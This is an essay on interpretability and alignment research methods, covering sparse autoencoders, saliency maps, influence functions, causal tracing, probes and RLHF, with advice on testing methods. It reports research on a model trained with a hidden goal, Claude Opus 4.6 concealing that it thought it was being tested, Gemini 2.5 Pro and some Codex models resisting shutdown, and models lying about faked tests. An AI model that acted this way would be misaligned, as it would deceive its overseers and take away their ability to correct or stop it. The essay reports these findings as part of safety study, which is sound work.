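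In the simplest version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, but BatchTopK, a variant that lets the number of active features differ between inputs, recovered only three. In a more realistic version, with some features much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, so the standard reconstruction score did not reflect that TopK had found about five times as many true features as the others.

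TopK's success may also be fragile. In another synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cover, its recovery rate fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of features it could use rose from 20 to 50.

Korznikov and colleagues next tested how well an SAE would score on real language models if part of it learned little or nothing. In one version, they froze the dictionary at random directions. In another, they froze the encoder. In the third, they let the dictionary change, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

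| Score | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results don't prove that trained SAEs learn nothing. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with another direction, which is a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions. The other two versions could also train half of their parts. But full SAEs and badly handicapped ones get nearly the same scores on the measures that researchers had used as evidence of meaningful features.

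In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures of how cleanly features separate concepts. With some settings, both measures gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained.

The other tests did not reliably distinguish SAEs that differed in only one setting, which is the comparison most papers on new designs make. Seven of the 34 scores could distinguish such SAEs with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other three used the 113 datasets Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled. Much of the apparent progress in SAE design may therefore have been noise.

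SAE features may be more stable than was widely believed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs learn the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow, whereas the common view was that a feature in a small dictionary splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. If they are right, larger dictionaries should still contain many of the features found by smaller ones, and SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Both predictions held for dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries, trained on two models that represent texts as lists of numbers.

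This fits the synthetic experiment, in which the SAEs also found mainly the most common features. Peng and colleagues see this pattern as a reason to build bigger SAEs, but it is less encouraging for safety researchers, because the concepts they most want to find, such as an intention to deceive, may be rare in the training data.

Bigger SAEs would also need enough data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, one design came close to the 500-million-token run on several standard tests, but only 2% of its features closely matched features from that run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Researchers who base an argument on a single feature should check that it reappears when they retrain the SAE.

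### What SAEs are still good for

All the practical tests above involve a known target, such as harmful intent or a chosen language, so researchers can collect labelled examples and train a probe. SAEs were meant for exploration, when nobody knows what to look for. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for that purpose, and probes or other supervised methods for concepts chosen in advance.

In one example from Google DeepMind's own work, researchers using SAEs to study why models make things up found features that were active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing in question. By changing these features, they could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or claim ignorance of something it knew. The researchers had not been looking for such features, so they would not have collected labels for them.

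The best-known success came from an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it, and SAEs were one of the tools they used. But teams also made progress without SAEs, by studying the model's behaviour and its training data. Google DeepMind researchers add that the teams had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents, which the SAE could help them find much as a good search engine would. They doubt that this would work on a model that had developed a hidden goal by itself.

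*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the loss of interest an overcorrection. It accepts that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variation in activations, but argues that researchers can work around this by including the unexplained part as a separate item when they diagram how a model reaches an answer. If that item matters a lot, they know the SAE has missed something. The essay also attributes some bad results to the automatic naming of features, which should improve as language models do.

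The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues explains part of the disagreement by separating four claims that people often conflate: that an SAE finds the right features, that people can understand them, that the model uses them, and that they help with a task. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a feature can work well for steering even if the model never reaches its answer that way in normal operation.

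SAEs now have competition in exploration too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) also compresses and rebuilds activations, but replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

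Like SAEs, these autoencoders learn by reducing reconstruction error, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested them on a complete task, in which AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data, which removes the main weakness of the hidden-goal experiment.

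A more basic objection is that SAEs may have been designed to solve a misdiagnosed problem. Cammarata, who helped find the original example of superposition in 2019, now thinks that researchers misread it and that most neurons are understandable as they are. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job, sometimes with small related ones. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, Goodfire, reports that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject.

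Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and both studies are only weeks old. The LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the work but points out that nobody outside the big laboratories can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs. If it does, the problem SAEs were designed to solve hardly existed.

### Which signals misled

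Reproduction was probably the most misleading of the five signals, because it looked like the strongest. Many groups found readable features in new models, and those findings were real. But partly random SAEs have features that are nearly as readable, so readable features have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and finding them in ten models adds little evidence. By mid-2024, hardly anyone had reproduced a case of an SAE doing a job better than a simpler method.

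Access to authors probably made this worse, because Nanda had mentored many of the newcomers, so their papers were not independent evidence. But access also helped, because Gao and Nanda admitted the problems with evaluation to anyone who asked.

The elegance of SAEs came from a theory about how models store concepts. Even if the theory is right, a concept like harmful intent may not be one of the features, or a simple combination of a few. As with CCS, researchers had to make an extra assumption, and the formula drew attention away from it. Golden Gate Claude showed that turning up a feature changes a model's behaviour, but this is little evidence about whether other methods could do it better.

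Many people could study SAEs because the cost was low, but for more than a year they mostly used the same scores and so missed the same problems. The low cost also helped correct the mistake. DeepMind released a large collection of trained SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so Kantamneni and colleagues could run their test without training their own. The publication venue was little evidence for or against the method.

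SAEs still help with exploration. Google DeepMind says it cut back its work on them because they did not seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. The signals were a good reason to try SAEs, but they did not show how much work SAEs deserved.

In the same December 2025 retrospective, the team says it made significant tactical errors in 2024. It judged its progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error helped. The team feels that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether SAEs could make activations readable in general.

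The team that trained the Gemma 2 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) now thinks it should have measured whether SAEs helped with concrete tasks, such as classifying unfamiliar prompts, removing knowledge from a model or uncovering a hidden goal. Its test on harmful intent needed fewer than 9,000 prompts and an ordinary linear probe for comparison. The team had trained the SAEs by the summer of 2024, so it could have run a test like this more than six months before it reported one.

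## What became of five other methods in safety research?

Sparse autoencoders lost much of their support after researchers compared them with simpler methods, but a bad result doesn't always have that effect. Critics found serious faults in four of the five methods below, and the fifth was expensive and awkward from the start. Researchers still use all five in 2026, though often for purposes their inventors didn't intend.

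### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's decision. For an image classifier, the simplest version is the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the list of pixel values and S is the model's score for a class such as "bird". A pixel gets a large value if changing it slightly would change the score a lot.

Researchers soon developed many variants. "Gradient × input" multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works backwards through the network. GradCAM uses a late layer to map the important regions, and guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation.

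Saliency methods spread partly because their pictures looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) notes that visual appeal often guided the methods' development. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of ways to explain image models, adds that the maps are easy to make and read, and that doctors can use them to find abnormal regions in X-rays.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so its map of a bird photograph should look very different from the trained network's map. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM did not change. Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed the test.

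An edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using any trained model, also produced maps that looked much like the saliency maps. A method that ignores the model is therefore about as likely to produce a neat outline of the bird as one that reflects the model, so the outline has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Gradient × input had a subtler problem. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are. The shape of the digit therefore appears even in the map of a random network. Randomising the weights did change the signs of the values, but someone looking only at the shape would have missed that.

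*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. The paper used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the correct label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. The 2018 result therefore doesn't justify rejecting guided backpropagation in general, but it did show that good-looking maps of ordinary photographs are poor evidence.

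The randomisation test has become a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to the maps from its own new image model. But the test doesn't catch everything, and *Feature salience* (2026) reports that maps tend to follow whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative, and calls for earlier successes to be re-examined. In brain scans, for example, lesions often stand out, so a map could highlight one whether or not the model used it. Barez and colleagues still recommend these methods for debugging and first-pass auditing, but not as the only evidence about how a model computes its answer.

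### Influence functions

Influence functions trace a model's output to its training data. The ideal experiment would remove one training example, retrain the model and see how the output changes, but nobody can afford to do that for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a formula from 1970s statistics that estimates the result without retraining:

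influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output to be explained. L is the model's error, and ∇L measures how that error changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training error curves around the final weights. A positive result means removing z should make the model worse at z′.

To see how the estimate works, suppose a model is a single number θ, trained to minimise the average of ½(θ − z)² over ten data points z. The best θ is their mean, say 5. If one of the points is 14, the method predicts that removing it will move θ by (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9, to 4.1. The true value, the mean of the other nine points, is 4.0.

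The method had a clear theoretical goal, and the paper won a prize at ICML. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied it to language models as an alternative to heatmaps over words.

The formula assumes that training has reached a point from which the error rises in every direction. Developers usually stop training a neural network before that point, and its error may be flat or even curve downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones.

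*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) showed that, roughly speaking, the formula instead predicts what would happen if someone adjusted the trained network to fit z less well while keeping its weights and other predictions close to where they were. That differs from retraining without z, but it can still help explain an output.

In 2023 Roger Grosse, who had worked on that reinterpretation, and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. A compact approximation of H made this possible. It was derived from one that Grosse and James Martens had published in 2015 as a way to train networks faster. A tool from a different field, and a researcher who knew both fields, therefore contributed a lot to the revival.

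Even when influence scores can be calculated for a large model, they may not pick out the right examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models by training each one twice, once on all the text and once after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself" or a mention of both France and Paris. They kept only the test questions that the first version got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences had probably made the difference. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

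Up to 86% did for one grammatical pattern, found in sentences like "There are few cars". The figure was at most 51% for two other patterns, 30% for reflexive pronouns, and 35% or 26% for facts, depending on the collection of text. Most of the other high-scoring sentences about grammar were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself".

The team also tried BM25, an ordinary keyword search. It found the reflexive pronouns perfectly and tied on another pattern, but did worse on the rest, including facts. The test on facts put BM25 at a disadvantage, though, because the team ranked sentences by how much better they matched the right answer than a wrong one. That left BM25 with little to search for except the name of the answer. When the team used only the right answer, BM25 did much better. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which BM25 beat an influence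 method at finding sentences that state a given fact.

Researchers are actively using influence functions again, and software such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) can run them on language models. But it isn't clear how often they beat a keyword search, and finding out takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) needed about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time to check its results by retraining.

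### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find where a language model stores a fact. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. The researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.1%. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again, but restores the original activations at one word and a few neighbouring layers:

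tracing effect = P(Seattle | noise, some activations restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

If restoring some activations brings "Seattle" back, they must carry information about the fact.

On average, the effects were largest in the early and middle layers, so Meng's team built an editing method, ROME, that changes the weights of one of those layers. ROME was very good at making a model state a new "fact", which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right layers.

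In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, one fact at a time, whether tracing shows where to edit. If it does, edits should work best where the tracing effect is strong. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and tried editing each fact at several layers. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most other layers. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

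Tracing predicted little about where edits would succeed, partly because ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict. A successful edit at the traced layer was therefore never good evidence that the model stored the fact there. Scores varied more with other editing methods, but tracing still explained at most 3.2% more of the variation.

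Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, which is a different question from where a change would be most effective. They don't conclude that the method is wrong. Their tests covered only short English prompts and two fairly small models.

Many researchers who edit models still use causal tracing to decide where to edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) calls locating a fact and then editing it a mainstream approach, and causal tracing a widely adopted way to locate the fact. *Moir* (2026) describes using tracing to choose which layers to edit in six models.

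Newer evidence gives them only limited support. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing success across the layers of two models that don't write strictly from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other, so the paper chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly. The 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it describes which layers work best overall, not which layer suits a particular fact.

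Causal tracing is still popular for choosing layers, although in the most careful test so far it did no better than using a fixed layer. This shows that a method can be widely used without being durably useful.

### Linear probes

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue what language models had learned about grammar. If a probe could distinguish nouns from verbs using a model's activations, researchers took this as a sign that the model represented the difference.

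Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that the probe might have learned the task by itself. It could use the activations simply to recognise each word and then memorise which words are nouns. To test for this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always have label 7 and "run" label 31. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising. They defined

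selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

and got the following results, in per cent, for 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The criticism therefore applied most strongly to complex probes, which were at least as popular as linear ones at the time. Switching to a linear probe lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and made the result much easier to interpret.

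*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised the control task as too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one random label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed a different measure, built on Hewitt and Liang's own code. Even a perfect control would not settle the larger question of whether a model uses the information it represents, because probes detect correlations, not causes (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

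These doubts matter less now that probes are used for a different purpose. A company that screens prompts for cyberattacks needs a probe that catches them, and it makes little difference whether the detection depends mainly on what the model represents or on what the probe learned. Kramár and colleagues used a linear probe as one of the baselines for their more complex designs. However, their probes do little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

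*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) comes close to a direct test of durability. It trained probes to recognise harmful requests on models from four families, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as they had on the original models, although the direction they relied on had rotated by up to 35°. Two directions 35° apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.82, which makes this result less surprising. On a separate set of prompts, however, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

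Control tasks are also still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a version of them to check 50 probes, all of which did better than their controls.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most people can recognise a good backflip, but few could write a formula that scores one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems on tasks like this. They showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. A reward model learned to predict the answers using

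P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it gives to the two clips. If these are 2 and 1, it predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the robot to earn more of the predicted reward, while people compared clips of its latest attempts.

The method took little of people's time. The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, and in general people judged less than 1% of what the system did. But the method was awkward to run, because the robot, the reward model and the human judgements all kept changing at once.

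Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons learned reproducing a deep reinforcement learning paper*, describes long waits between attempts, heavy computing needs and results so unstable that one run was not enough. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was still hard to reproduce years later, when OpenAI was using it on language models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) attributes this to small coding details that affect stability, the difficulty of judging long answers and long training times. Somebody who chose methods by how easily outsiders could reproduce them would probably have rejected RLHF.

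InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, changed many people's minds. Human evaluators preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred answers from models trained with RLHF to those from models trained with the simpler method of only imitating answers that people had written.

How much RLHF adds to imitation is still disputed. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that imitation works nearly as well. A commenter was baffled by this because they thought RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That overstates RLHF's role, since OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on example conversations written by people.

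RLHF has changed a great deal since then. *Relax* (2026) recounts that, for mathematics and programming, developers can now replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that this doesn't extend to tasks that are hard to check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore advises using checkable rewards wherever possible and keeping learned reward models for goals such as open-ended helpfulness.

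*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, includes an RLHF stage that takes its rewards from an existing open model and collects no new human judgements. The idea of learning a reward from comparisons has lasted, but little else remains of the 2017 procedure. The idea also hasn't solved the hardest problems in alignment, since Barez and colleagues don't consider it robust against a model that deceives its developers.

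### Comparing seven methods

The table adds the two methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Signals at adoption | Decisive test | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Cheap; striking pictures | Randomising the model's weights (2018) | Common for debugging; weak as an explanation |
| Influence functions | Prize-winning ICML paper; elegant; costly for large models | Comparison with retraining (2020–2022) | Reinterpreted and revived |
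| Causal tracing | NeurIPS paper; intuitive; successful edits | Comparison with editing success, fact by fact (2023) | Widely used, even to choose where to edit |
| Linear probes | Workshop paper; simple; very cheap | Random labels (2019) | Standard baseline and monitoring tool |
| RLHF | NeurIPS paper; costly; hard to reproduce | Human evaluation of InstructGPT (2022) | Standard, in a changed form |
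| Sparse autoencoders | Elegant; cheap for small models; many groups found readable features | Comparison with linear probes (2025) | Less popular; useful for exploration |
| Contrast-consistent search | ICLR paper; elegant; cheap; no labels | Proof that arbitrary properties fit the formula (2023) | Rarely competitive; the broader idea continues |

Seven cases are enough to disprove a rule that allows no exceptions. RLHF shows that a method can last even if it is expensive and hard to reproduce. Linear probes show that a method can last despite a damaging critique and without a prestigious venue.

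In several cases the critics also replaced a part that should have mattered with something arbitrary, such as random weights, random labels or a question about animals, and found that the method scored about as well as before. Most of these tests needed few enough resources that the original authors could have run them. But a method was more likely to be on this list if somebody had run such a test, so the list can't show how often such tests expose a problem.

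It also can't show how well any signal predicts success, because changing one debatable verdict about which methods lasted can turn a bad sign into a good one. Suppose that only linear probes and RLHF count as having lasted. One of those two needed few resources to run, at least on small models, as did four of the other five methods. Needing few resources then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.6, which makes it a bad sign. But one could argue that today's RLHF is a different method from the one in the 2017 paper. Then only linear probes lasted. They needed few resources, as did four of the other six methods, so the ratio rises to 1.5.

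All seven methods are also well known, because nobody writes histories of the ones that disappeared without a critique. Hindsight affects the rest of the table too, since it's easy to call a test decisive after opinion has changed and to remember the early signals that fit the outcome. Researchers may also drop a method because a famous group did or because something newer came along, so a method that is out of fashion may still work.

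### What a fair study would look like

A better study would start with every method for aligning, inspecting or monitoring AI systems that researchers proposed in a single year, including those that appeared only on forums or company websites. The organisers would sample these at random, so that forgotten methods were as likely to be chosen as famous ones.

Within a few months, before anyone could know the outcomes, raters would score each method's signals. Those judging elegance would see copies without the authors' names or the venue. Other people would record the venue, how much compute the method needed, whether the authors answered a standard email, and whether anyone had reproduced the result. Two people would score each signal separately, because a signal that raters can't agree on is not much use.

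Five years later, a new group who had not seen the scores would check who still used each method and whether it met the standard for durable usefulness. The organisers would have to write down in advance how to count a method that is still used only in a changed form, as RLHF is. They should also test a random sample of the methods nobody had used, because otherwise they couldn't tell a method that failed from one that nobody had tried.

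The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose 10% of new methods last, and a signal appears in 60% of those and 40% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. With 100 methods, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9 to 2.6, which includes 1, the ratio for a signal that carries no information. With 300 methods, it would run from about 1.1 to 2.1.

A study of methods from 2026 would not have results until 2031. A study of methods from 2021 would have results now, but many raters would recognise the famous methods and know what had happened to them.

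## How should a researcher decide what to build on?

Nobody has run that study, so researchers still have to choose without knowing what most early signals are worth. They can get better evidence themselves by trying a method for a couple of weeks before giving it months. The cases so far suggest six steps:

1. Name the job the method should do, and a task that would show whether it does it.
2. Run the simplest baseline on that task, and tune it well.
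3. Before running the new method, write down which results would make you stop.
4. Reproduce one central result from the paper.
5. Test the method where it should fail if its explanation is wrong.
6. If it passes, commit in stages, with a review after each.

### Naming the job

"Flagging conversations in which a coding agent falsely says it ran the tests" is a better job for a detector than "detecting deception", which is too vague to test. A researcher can count how many of those conversations the detector finds. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues want researchers to spell out what people would do differently because of a finding. Doing this also helps to define the job. For example, if a person will review every flagged conversation, the detector can't raise many false alarms.

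Alignment researchers have an extra difficulty because the systems they worry about most don't exist yet. In its December 2025 essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends choosing a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a meaningful intermediate goal, such as detecting deception in future AI systems. The proxy task is something measurable on today's models, such as catching them when they lie about having faked a test. A proxy task is a good choice only if success on it would convince the researcher that they had made progress towards the North Star.

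The team admits that this proxy task may not qualify, and that it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until there are more realistic examples to study. A researcher with six months and a new deception detector might therefore stop at the first step, or spend the time collecting such examples.

### Simple methods first

The team's advice on baselines is "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest and least resource-intensive methods, such as prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying something more complex only if those fail. A complicated method is welcome if it does better.

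The team followed this advice when it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The model was solving maths problems and had learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. The researchers read its reasoning, and it seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations. The explanation may not cover other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

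For the deception detector, the obvious baselines are a linear probe and a second language model that reads the conversation. The researcher should spend as much effort tuning them as tuning the new method, because weak baselines produced many of the inflated gains described earlier. If a baseline already detects deception well enough, the researcher can end the trial.

### Deciding when to stop

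Once the baseline has a score, the researcher can decide how much better the new method has to be. Suppose the baseline gets 90% of 500 test conversations right. The margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, so a one-point lead would be weak evidence that the new method is better. The researcher might require a five-point lead within two weeks. Writing this down before testing the new method makes it harder to relax the requirement after a disappointing result, or to keep changing settings until one run happens to meet it.

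The DeepMind team also aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there is no sign that it is. It advises people who are exploring without a fixed task to step back every few days and ask what they have found. When time runs out, it advises them to talk to somebody outside the project. They can extend the deadline once, to another fixed date. The team accepts that some work, such as designing new architectures, needs longer. Nanda defends the general approach by arguing that most research directions aren't fruitful, so people need a way to find that out quickly.

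Two weeks is rarely enough to reproduce a whole paper from scratch, since Raff's successful attempts took a median of 54 days. It may be enough to reproduce one result if the authors have released their code and data. The researcher should pick the result that their own project depends on. For instance, someone who plans to retrain a detector on new models needs to reproduce the training, not just run the finished detector.

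### Testing the explanation

Critics tested saliency maps and probes by replacing something that should have affected the results with something random. To design a similar test, a researcher can write down why the method is supposed to work, think of another explanation for its results, and find cases where the two explanations would lead to different results.

The paper may say that its detector responds to a model's intention to deceive when it only responds to talk about lying. A researcher can test this with an honest summary of a novel about a con artist and a deliberately false report that "all 40 tests passed". A deception detector should flag the report and not the summary, while a detector that responds to talk about lying would do the opposite.

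A project that the DeepMind team supervised tested an explanation by building something with it. Two researchers compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. The biggest differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The researchers guessed that the base model could also do this but was bad at timing it. They had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which would have been surprising if their guess had been wrong.

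### What is a two-week trial worth?

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new method has a 20% chance of lasting. Building on it takes 26 weeks, and if it lasts it will be worth 100 weeks of work to the researcher. Staying with the older technique counts as zero. The average value of committing at once is

0.2 × 100 − 26 = −6 weeks

Now suppose that a two-week trial passes 80% of the methods that last and 30% of the rest. Out of 100 methods, 16 of the 20 that last would pass, and so would 24 of the other 80. That makes 40 passes, of which 40% are methods that last. If the researcher builds on the method only when it passes, the average value is

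0.4 × (0.4 × 100 − 26) − 2 = +3.6 weeks

The trial wrongly rejects a fifth of the methods that last, but it is still worthwhile because it usually saves the researcher from spending 26 weeks on a method that doesn't last.

Whether a trial is worth running depends on how promising the method looked to begin with. The table changes only that number.

| Chance that the method lasts | Commit at once | Run the trial first | Best choice |
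|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −16.0 weeks | −3.1 weeks | Neither |
| 20% | −6.0 weeks | +3.6 weeks | Trial |
| 40% | +14.0 weeks | +17.0 weeks | Trial |
| 60% | +34.0 weeks | +30.4 weeks | Commit at once |

With these numbers, the trial is the best choice if the method's chance of lasting is between about 15% and 49%. Below that range, good methods are too rare to be worth looking for with this trial. Above it, the expected loss from wrongly rejecting a good method is greater than what the trial saves.

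A trial can also be too easy. If a method has a 20% chance of lasting, the trial is no longer worth running once more than 47% of the methods that don't last can pass it. A researcher can roughly estimate that pass rate by running the same trial on something useless, such as a probe with random weights. If the useless probe passes, the trial needs to be harder.

A later review can add more value. Suppose the method passes the trial and the researcher reviews it after eight of the 26 weeks. They know more by then, so 90% of the methods that last pass the review, and only 20% of the others do. Stopping after a failed review saves the remaining 18 weeks, and the average value of the plan rises from 3.6 weeks to 5.7. This assumes that errors in the trial and the review are independent, so the review should test something new, such as whether the method works on a different model.

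### Can researchers game a proxy task?

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being good when people optimise for it. The DeepMind essay gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". This detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways in which the proxy task differs from the real goal, test on different data, and change the task if it stops tracking the goal.

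Future models may also behave differently from the ones tested. One way to get a model to reveal a secret is to write the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. A commenter on the essay suspected that this works partly because today's models aren't looking out for it, and suggested teaching a model about the trick and then trying it again. The essay favors studying problems that arise naturally in real models, but one of its authors agreed that a specially trained model is useful for testing a specific problem that researchers expect. A researcher who wants a method to last could test it on both kinds of model.

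Yogesh makes a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Research on a model's internals can succeed by teaching people how the model works or by improving a score on some task. Yogesh expects researchers to pursue scores instead of understanding because scores are easier to see. Interpretability researchers would then put extra effort into studying activations, get worse scores than simpler methods that don't use activations, and drop work that was teaching them something.

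Losing to a simpler method is a good reason to drop a tool, but Yogesh is right that an explanation can still be worth keeping after such a loss. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly, by checking a prediction that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. The hybrid model is an example. This approach works only if funders and reviewers reward good predictions even when they don't improve a benchmark score.

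### Does slow work need more protection?

The dispute over DeepMind's change of direction is largely about how long researchers should work on something without practical results. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the situation to Galileo's. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary for a telescope that could spot distant ships, but nobody had a practical reason to point one at the sky. Galileo did so anyway and discovered Jupiter's moons.

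A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, but hoped to shed light on the deepest questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay. Galileo also got results quickly. He heard about the telescope in June 1609 and sketched the Moon through one that same year. The story supports working on questions with no obvious use, but not going for years without results.

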